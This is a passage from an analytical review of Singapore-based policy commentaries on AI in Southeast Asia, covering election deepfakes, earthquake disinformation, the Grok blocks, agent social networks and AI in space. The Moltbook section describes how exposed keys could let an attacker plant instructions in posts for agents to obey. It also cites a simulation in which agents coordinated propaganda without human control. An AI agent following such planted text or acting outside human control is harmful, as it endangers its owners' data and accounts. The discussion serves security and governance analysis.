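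Trajano and Priamarizki preferred disclosure, and the Philippines came closest to what they wanted. Its Commission on Elections required candidates to register their websites, blogs and social media accounts. Campaigns could use AI if they disclosed it, but they could not use deepfakes. Singapore barred deepfakes of candidates, but the two found three gaps in its law: the rules applied only during the official election period, left out private conversations and did not protect influential people who were not standing.

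Jalli and Wihardja went further, asking for compulsory labels on AI-generated political content, accountability for social media companies, rules for those who create disinformation as well as those who spread it, and access to platform data for researchers. The last proposal is the most useful in either article, because without that data nobody can tell whether microtargeting deserves the attention Trajano and Priamarizki gave it.

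Singapore voted on 3 May 2025 and the Philippines on 12 May. The Singapore authorities' best-known online intervention during the campaign was an order to Meta to block Facebook posts by foreigners, which did not concern deepfakes. A study of influence operations in the wider region in 2024 and 2025, described in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, involved researchers from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. They found that familiar patterns of misinformation continued, alongside newer campaigns that ordinary people and domestic groups ran openly. This gives little support to the forecast of an AI-driven surge.

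### The Myanmar earthquake

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, during a civil war. It affected more than a million people and displaced close to 70,000. In *Disasters and Disinformation* (2025), Keith Paolo Landicho, who works on disaster relief at RSIS, and Trajano described how false news spread in the days that followed. The military had shut down telecommunications, so people were desperate for news, and profiteers supplied false news to earn advertising money from clicks. One viral video showed invented destruction and put temples in the wrong places in Mandalay.

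Fact-checkers confirm that AI fakes spread widely, and Atkinson (2025), in *AI-generated videos go viral after deadly Myanmar earthquake*, found that they had gained millions of views. But much of the false material did not involve AI. DW found that one video, which users said was from Thailand, showed real damage in the Chinese city of Ruili. It also debunked a theory that a secret American weapon had caused the earthquake. Digital Insight Lab, a group that counters misinformation in Myanmar, saw viral footage from Syria and Malaysia as well as AI-generated videos, according to a news report on Magzter. A tool that detects AI-generated video would have missed the old footage from Syria and Malaysia.

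Landicho and Trajano worried that disinformation could delay rescues, make people less willing to follow safety instructions and disrupt coordination between aid agencies, but they gave no case from Myanmar in which this happened. They compared the disinformation in Myanmar with manipulated images of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria and deceptive photographs of Hurricane Helene in the United States in 2024. They also noted that AI helps in disasters, for example by predicting floods.

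Landicho and Trajano's model was Ukraine, which uses AI tools to detect harmful narratives and coordinated campaigns early, and has set up a Center for Combating Disinformation and a Centre for Strategic Communication to organise the response. It also relies on partners in the European Union and NATO. They wanted Southeast Asian countries to build similar national bodies and regional partnerships. ASEAN's disaster plans call for accurate and timely information but have no protocol for countering falsehoods, so they asked ASEAN to add one, along with training and real-time information sharing.

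They acknowledged that a disaster in Southeast Asia differs from a war in Eastern Europe. A bigger difficulty with the comparison is who would run the national body. Ukraine's centres belong to a government that most Ukrainians support against an invader. In Myanmar the job would fall to the military, which had cut off communications and, according to the UN Human Rights Office, continued its air strikes in areas hit by the earthquake. The junta would probably use an official power to label news as false against its opponents. The case for a regional protocol is therefore stronger than that for a national centre, at least in Myanmar, although ASEAN would still need the junta's consent to act there.

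The problem continued after the emergency. By August 2025, CDAC Network's *Snapshot* (2025) found that many communities still lacked access to trustworthy information they needed to get aid, and that local media were short of resources. In December, Landicho returned to the subject with a different co-author. *The New Disaster Frontier* (Erokhin and Landicho, 2025) argued that ASEAN was concentrating on using AI to predict disasters and that this was not enough.

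### Three countries block Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on his social network, X. Around the turn of 2026, users were asking it to "undress" photographs of real people, including children. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week.

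| Country | Blocked | Grounds | Restored | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Human rights and dignity; protection of women and children | From 1 February | Written commitments from X on technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter policies and incident response |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 23 January | X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place |
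| Philippines | 16 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act (Republic Act 10175) | 21 January | xAI pledged to disable image manipulation and exclude pornography |

Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical protections. X's answers dealt mainly with how users could report harmful images, Bernama reported, but the regulator wanted the company to stop Grok from producing them. The regulator also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

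In CO26015, *Grok* (2026), Trajano called the blocks a "regulatory pivot" that turned Southeast Asian states from late adopters of AI rules into early movers. She thought the three governments acted because they had political incentives, cared about their international reputation and had practice in blocking websites for pornography, gambling and illegal sales. They already had the laws and the technical means, so they could move within days. She rejected the explanation that two mostly Muslim countries and a mostly Catholic one were offended by nudity, because other religious and conservative societies had seen similar harms and had not acted as forcefully.

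The comparison with other religious countries shows that religion alone cannot explain the blocks, but not that religion was irrelevant. Governments gained experience by blocking pornography and gambling, which religious voters tend to oppose, so the legal tools that Trajano credits may have moral origins. The settlement in Manila also went beyond consent and child protection. Manila Bulletin (2026) reported a pledge to exclude all pornographic material from the platform.

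Trajano's opening sentence refers to Britain's "banning" of Grok, but Britain had not banned it. The regulator Ofcom was investigating X and could fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later in the commentary, Trajano correctly describes the British position as an investigation and a proposed ban.

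### Was the region an early mover?

Trajano's article was up to date when the Lowy Institute first published it on 19 January, when all three blocks were in force. The Philippines and Malaysia had restored access by the time RSIS reissued it on 27 January, but the new version did not mention this. The blocks lasted five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia.

The region acted first, and Grok returned with restrictions as a result. Officials in all three countries promised to keep monitoring it. Indonesia's ministry said it would reimpose the block if it found violations, ANTARA reported. In the Philippines, the government conducted a review before lifting its ban, and a senior cybercrime official said his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

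It is harder to say how much of the change was due to Southeast Asia. X announced limits on undressing real people hours before the Philippines declared its block, SpaceDaily reported, and by then the company also faced an investigation in California. Indonesia and Malaysia may have helped force that announcement, but the Philippines can't have. Its technology secretary was ready to lift the block almost as soon as he had imposed it, he told GMA News. A Philippine critic, in DPEX Network's *PH's AI ban* (2026), called the episode both bureaucratic overreach and "corporate capitulation". The charge of overreach is debatable, since the images were plainly harmful, but five days is a short time to test whether a chatbot's new safeguards hold.

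Events have supported Trajano's warning more than her headline claim. She wrote that blocks without common standards would fragment regulation, leave people unprotected where safeguards were weakest and push users towards workarounds. The three governments then negotiated separately with the same company and reopened access on three different dates. Manila announced an end to image manipulation, while Jakarta accepted limits on certain features.

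To avoid this, she wanted ASEAN to agree on principles for sexual deepfakes and child protection, building on its existing declaration against the online exploitation of children. Providers of high-risk systems would assess risks, design image tools to be safe, take down harmful content quickly and talk to regulators before launching a product. In October 2026, Phar and Li were still urging ASEAN to build its own AI governance (*A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance*, 2026). Vietnam, the only country in the region with a comprehensive AI law, was not among the three that blocked Grok. Those three acted quickly under powers they already had, so "early enforcer" would describe them better than "early mover in AI oversight".

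Her approval of the blocks is also in tension with the March 2025 article, which dismissed blanket bans, though the two can be reconciled because the Grok blocks were temporary and aimed at one product with an identifiable fault. But Trajano did not discuss how else a government might use the same powers, and Indonesia has since provided an example. In October 2026, its communications ministry, which had blocked Grok, defended a rule requiring takedowns within four hours. Berlian (2026), in *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam Masyarakat*, reported the ministry's assurance that the rule was not meant to silence the public.

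By 8 November, the Indonesian groups SAFEnet and Remotivi had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media posts, up from 73 two months earlier, and attributed 94 of the 127 to requests from the ministry, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). Alfianto (2026), in *127 Konten Kritis Dibatasi di Medsos, 74 % Dikaitkan dengan Permintaan Komdigi*, describes the posts as critical content. The ministry has offered to compare its records with the groups' and says it is preparing a system for giving public notice before it cuts off access, but by mid-November it had not set a date.

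## Cybercrime, AI agents and computing in space

Trajano's other security articles of 2026 deal with AI that does more of the work itself than in the Grok affair, where a person typed each harmful request. *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security* (Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab, 2026), published in January, introduced a Future Issues bulletin that drew on a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented emergency and decide what to do at each stage. For the exercise, held in October 2025, RSIS invited policymakers, practitioners and people from industry to test their responses to AI-enabled cyber incidents in Singapore and the wider region. Gil Baram of the University of California, Berkeley, and Derek Manky of the security company Fortinet led the discussions.

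The exercise was mainly a test of decision-making. Trajano and colleagues argue that AI has mostly made fraud, impersonation and malware faster, cheaper and easier for beginners, rather than creating new kinds of crime. Officials may have to respond before they know who is attacking, why, or how far the attack has spread. Police investigations, court procedures and diplomacy all work more slowly than such a response requires. The authors therefore think that security must be reassessed, and that governments should settle in advance who makes decisions, who informs whom and when to escalate.

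Elsewhere in the bulletin, Himal Ojha of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that already use automation at every stage, from sending mass scam messages to laundering money through cryptocurrency. Another contributor, Fitriani of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that Australia relies on existing laws that apply to any technology, and that its eSafety Commissioner can act against online harm even when the offender is abroad.

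The advice is sensible, but the introduction doesn't describe the scenario or report where the participants went wrong. A reader can't tell how much of the pressure came from AI, since an ordinary ransomware attack also forces quick decisions on poor information. The authors wanted to keep existing frameworks and sharpen them. Four months later, Trajano and Cayabyab were less confident that rules written for people would work for AI agents.

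### Moltbook and the 1.5 million keys

*Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern* (Trajano and Cayabyab, 2026) was published as CO26115 on 28 May 2026, and the Lowy Institute's version is nearly identical. Its main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which Meta bought in March. Moltbook resembles Reddit, except that its accounts are meant to belong to agents, which post, comment and vote. It is closely associated with OpenClaw, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as an open-source framework for building agents that connect to outside tools and services.

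The commentary reports that a data breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million authentication keys. It links to Vertu, a seller of luxury phones, but the figure originally comes from *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, the security company that investigated the site. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the code. Like many sites, Moltbook sent each visitor's browser a key to its database. This is safe if the database has rules about which records a visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's had none. Anyone who found the key could read the whole database and rewrite posts, and Wiz's researchers found it within minutes.

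Besides the 1.5 million keys, they found 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords to other companies' services. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the last gap a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

Wiz's original account changes the meaning of the figure. Wiz reported that researchers had found the keys exposed, not that anyone had stolen them, although it could not vouch for what had been posted while the database was open. Each key belonged to one registered agent, and about 17,000 people owned all 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and people could post while pretending to be agents. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets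 of bots".

Trajano and Cayabyab wrote that attackers could have used the keys to make agents extract or delete sensitive data. The keys gave control of Moltbook accounts, not of the owners' computers, so an attacker would also have had to plant an instruction in a post or message and wait for an agent to read and obey it, a technique known as prompt injection. Wiz edited a live post, which showed that text could be planted. The damage would then have depended on what each owner had allowed the agent to do, and would have been much greater if the agent had access to the owner's email or bank account than if it could only post on Moltbook.

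Moltbook is therefore weaker evidence of autonomous behaviour than the commentary implies. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), Garcia and two colleagues analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They found that many patterns matched those on human sites. Activity and popularity were very unequal, for example, and interest in a post faded with time. But these statistics can't show whether an agent chose what to write or followed its owner's instructions.

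### Why Southeast Asia might be exposed

Trajano and Cayabyab gave three main reasons for concern in Southeast Asia. The region has many languages and sensitive political divisions, so swarms of agents could spread false stories tailored to each audience and create the appearance of public agreement. Its digital economies are closely connected, which could help malicious agents automate fraud or manipulate transactions across borders. Governments also differ greatly in technical expertise and ability to monitor threats, so attackers could look for the weakest country. Trajano and Cayabyab also feared that agents would ignore norms of racial and religious harmony. They cited a religion invented by Moltbook's agents, which they called trivial but harmful without saying whom it had harmed.

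Jalli and Wihardja make a stronger case about language in Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia*. AI can now write propaganda in many languages, but the systems that platforms use to remove it work much worse in Burmese, Khmer and Tagalog than in English, because they have less text to learn from. These systems may miss coded hate speech that a local reader would recognise at once. To show how uneven capacity is, Jalli and Wihardja cite an index of AI readiness in 195 countries that places Singapore 7th and Myanmar 173rd.

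The argument about trade and payments is less well supported. Trajano and Cayabyab gave no example of an agent manipulating transactions in the region and no estimate of how many people there used Moltbook. Their worry that automated systems in markets and on social media could act faster than people can intervene is similar to the concern about "hyperwar" in the 2023 arms race commentary.

### Regulating the design of agents

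Trajano and Cayabyab wanted regulators to spend less effort on moderating content and more on how agent systems are built. (Malaysia had asked for something similar when it told X to stop Grok from producing sexual images.) They named four elements but described them only briefly. In practice they would work roughly as follows:

- Identity standards would let a website check which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. On Moltbook, this would have made it harder for people to pose as agents.
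- Access controls would give an agent only the permissions its task requires, an approach called "least privilege". An attacker who hijacked an agent that can read a calendar could not use it to send money.
- Logs would record what an agent did and on whose instructions, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident.
- Liability rules would settle in advance who pays for the harm. Trajano and Cayabyab did not say whether this should be the agent's owner, its developer or the platform.

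This plan is better than judging millions of posts one at a time. But the fault at Moltbook was an ordinary failure to secure a database, which agent identities or liability rules would not have fixed. Liability rules also require binding law, whereas the commentary's main regional proposal is to adapt ASEAN's soft law.

Trajano and Cayabyab also wanted ASEAN to work with the EU, the OECD, INTERPOL, standards bodies and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. They suggested joint test environments with North America, Europe and East Asia, where researchers could check whether people can stop an AI agent before it does damage. This is the most practical of the international proposals because a few willing governments could begin without waiting for all of ASEAN. The commentary does not rank the others.

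### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore already had guidance on much of this. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed a framework for AI agents that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. Trajano and Cayabyab called it simply the "world's first" and linked to a paid press release.

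The framework has four parts. Organisations should choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its powers before using it; make named people accountable and require human approval at important points; test and monitor the agent; and train the people who use it. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

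IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agent identity, access controls and logging, three of the commentary's four elements. IMDA issued a revised version on 20 May, eight days before CO26115, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, limits what an agent may do with requests to its IT department according to how much damage a mistake could do and whether staff could reverse it. The agent handles the simplest 60 per cent alone, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

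The revised version also covers risks from interactions between agents, which may misunderstand one another, pursue conflicting goals or, in the case of pricing agents, settle on higher prices without being told to. IMDA concedes that such behaviour is harder to predict when agents belong to different organisations. Moltbook is an extreme example, with agents from thousands of owners on one site. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and it does little to constrain a hobbyist abroad who registers thousands of them. Trajano and Cayabyab were right that such platforms make responsibility harder to assign.

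IMDA also advises against installing OpenClaw on devices that hold sensitive data and recommends using several agents with narrow tasks rather than one with unrestricted access. Trajano and Cayabyab cited an earlier IMDA warning to the same effect.

### Observed and projected risks

Jalli and Wihardja also want regulators to look beyond content, but they focus on the platforms. They argue that social media companies' business models reward harmful material, and that the companies' tools for finding coordinated accounts may miss agents that adapt to one another. They propose tests of how groups of agents behave, a regional network for reporting incidents and a right for users to know when they are dealing with AI. They doubt that ASEAN will soon adopt binding rules like the EU's, and point out that Vietnam's AI law was written with generative AI rather than agents in mind.

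They are also more open than Trajano and Cayabyab about the evidence, acknowledging little sign so far of agent-driven propaganda in Southeast Asia. Their main evidence is an experiment at the University of Southern California, in which researchers had simple agents act as influence operators on a simulated social network. The agents coordinated and amplified one another's posts without human control.

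| Risk | Status when the articles appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of agents' keys and private messages | Observed | Wiz found them in Moltbook's database |
| One person controlling many agents | Observed | About 17,000 owners had registered 1.5 million agents |
| Criminals using AI in scams and money laundering | Observed in Southeast Asia | Ojha's article in the January bulletin |
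| Agents promoting one another's propaganda | Observed in a simulation | The experiment that Fulcrum describes |
| Agents spreading propaganda in Southeast Asia | Mostly projected | Fulcrum calls the evidence limited |
| Agents manipulating payments across the region | Projected | Trajano and Cayabyab gave no case |

The observed risks are serious enough to justify limiting access and keeping logs now. The case that agent swarms pose a special danger to Southeast Asia rested mainly on forecasts.

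### AI on board satellites

Trajano wrote her two commentaries on space with Iuna Tsyrulneva of NTU's Earth Observatory of Singapore. In the first, *SpaceAI for Sustainability* (CO25246, 22 December 2025), they used "SpaceAI" to mean any combination of AI and space technology. A satellite that analyses its own pictures can send down a short result instead of every image. Galassia-5, a satellite built at the National University of Singapore, will test this by detecting ships. AI can also forecast possible collisions up to seven days ahead and help satellites save fuel. On the ground, the Philippine Space Agency uses it to find landslides in satellite images.

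Trajano and Tsyrulneva thought the region's space programmes were too fragmented. They proposed joint satellite missions and a common standard that would let countries run approved AI models on one another's satellites. They also suggested federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. This would suit governments that want better forecasts of haze or floods but won't hand over sensitive images. To address skills shortages and outdated rules, they wanted a national space strategy for Singapore, training that combines AI with space engineering, and standards for transparency, accountability and sustainable launches.

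The proposals are practical because they build on satellites and agencies that already exist. The claim about sustainability is harder to assess because Trajano and Tsyrulneva did not estimate whether SpaceAI would save more than it uses, though they acknowledged that AI consumes water and causes emissions.

### Data centres in orbit

In the second commentary, *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Advantage* (CO26029), Trajano and Tsyrulneva (February 2026) asked whether the region could extend its success with data centres into space. They cited a forecast that the Southeast Asian market would grow by 14.24 per cent a year to reach US$30.47 billion by 2030. Singapore has a test site for data centres in hot, humid climates, which aims to cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent.

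An orbital data centre would run on sunlight and need neither a power grid nor fresh water. Trajano and Tsyrulneva acknowledged the difficulties. Space is cold but has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to pump heat to large external panels that radiate it, which adds weight and cost. Radiation damages electronics, and tropical cloud and rain interrupt laser and high-frequency radio links to the ground. They also cited delays of more than 100 milliseconds as a reason not to send raw data to Earth. That is less convincing, because a tenth of a second hardly matters when sending a large file, and the link's capacity matters much more.

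They concluded that the first orbital data centres would complement those on the ground, mainly by processing data that satellites collect. Southeast Asia had no publicly announced project, few suppliers of suitable components and no affordable launches, so they advised the region to find a role in other countries' projects. Singapore could use its undersea cables to connect ground stations across ASEAN, so that when cloud covers one station, a satellite can send its data to another. ASEAN could extend its existing templates for data management and cross-border transfers to computing in orbit, and governments could cooperate on radio spectrum.

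The ground stations are the best idea in the commentary, because they use the region's geography and cables to provide something satellite operators need. The link to the region's data centres is weaker, because methods for cooling computers in humid air are of little use in the vacuum of space, although experience with liquid cooling might help.

Trajano and Tsyrulneva also overlooked work at their own university, NTU. A team there had studied space data centres since 2021, according to GovInsider's *Open architecture offers 'third way' for Singapore*. The team's leader, Professor Wen, wants Singapore to supply technology within an open architecture, much as it found a place in the aircraft and semiconductor supply chains. His proposal fits the commentary's advice and gives Singapore a more specific role.

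The industry has moved quickly. Starcloud-1, a small satellite with an Nvidia AI chip, had already reached orbit in November 2025 (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). Its maker raised another $250 million in August 2026, but Dina (2026) warns in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company may struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Google's Project Suncatcher, which Trajano and Tsyrulneva had cited as a sign of progress, now has a launch contract with Blue Origin (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). On 25 November the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for its orbital data centres (AFP, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). Six days later Nvidia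 unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

Most of this is still money, permits and plans, so the forecast of a modest start remains reasonable. But the scale of SpaceX's plan reveals a gap in CO26029. In it, Trajano and Tsyrulneva discuss data centres that could add a vast number of satellites but do not mention debris or crowded orbits, which they had warned about two months earlier.

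Countries other than the United States and China are also pursuing computing in space. Amir (2026) reports in *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* that a consortium based in France, with money from the United Arab Emirates, plans 50 Earth-observation satellites equipped with AI for about $1 billion. This plan is close to the use Trajano and Tsyrulneva expected to come first, and is a more realistic model for ASEAN than SpaceX.

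Nuclear power is another possible answer to the demand for electricity. Cayabyab, Ang and Trajano (2026), in *Powering the AI Era*, wrote that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, with demand growing by about 12 per cent a year, and argued that access to power increasingly determines where companies build them. According to Delgado (2026), in *Southeast Asia revisits nuclear power plans for AI data centers*, nearly half of Southeast Asia's countries could have nuclear energy in the 2030s if they pursue their plans, but the region has not produced any yet.
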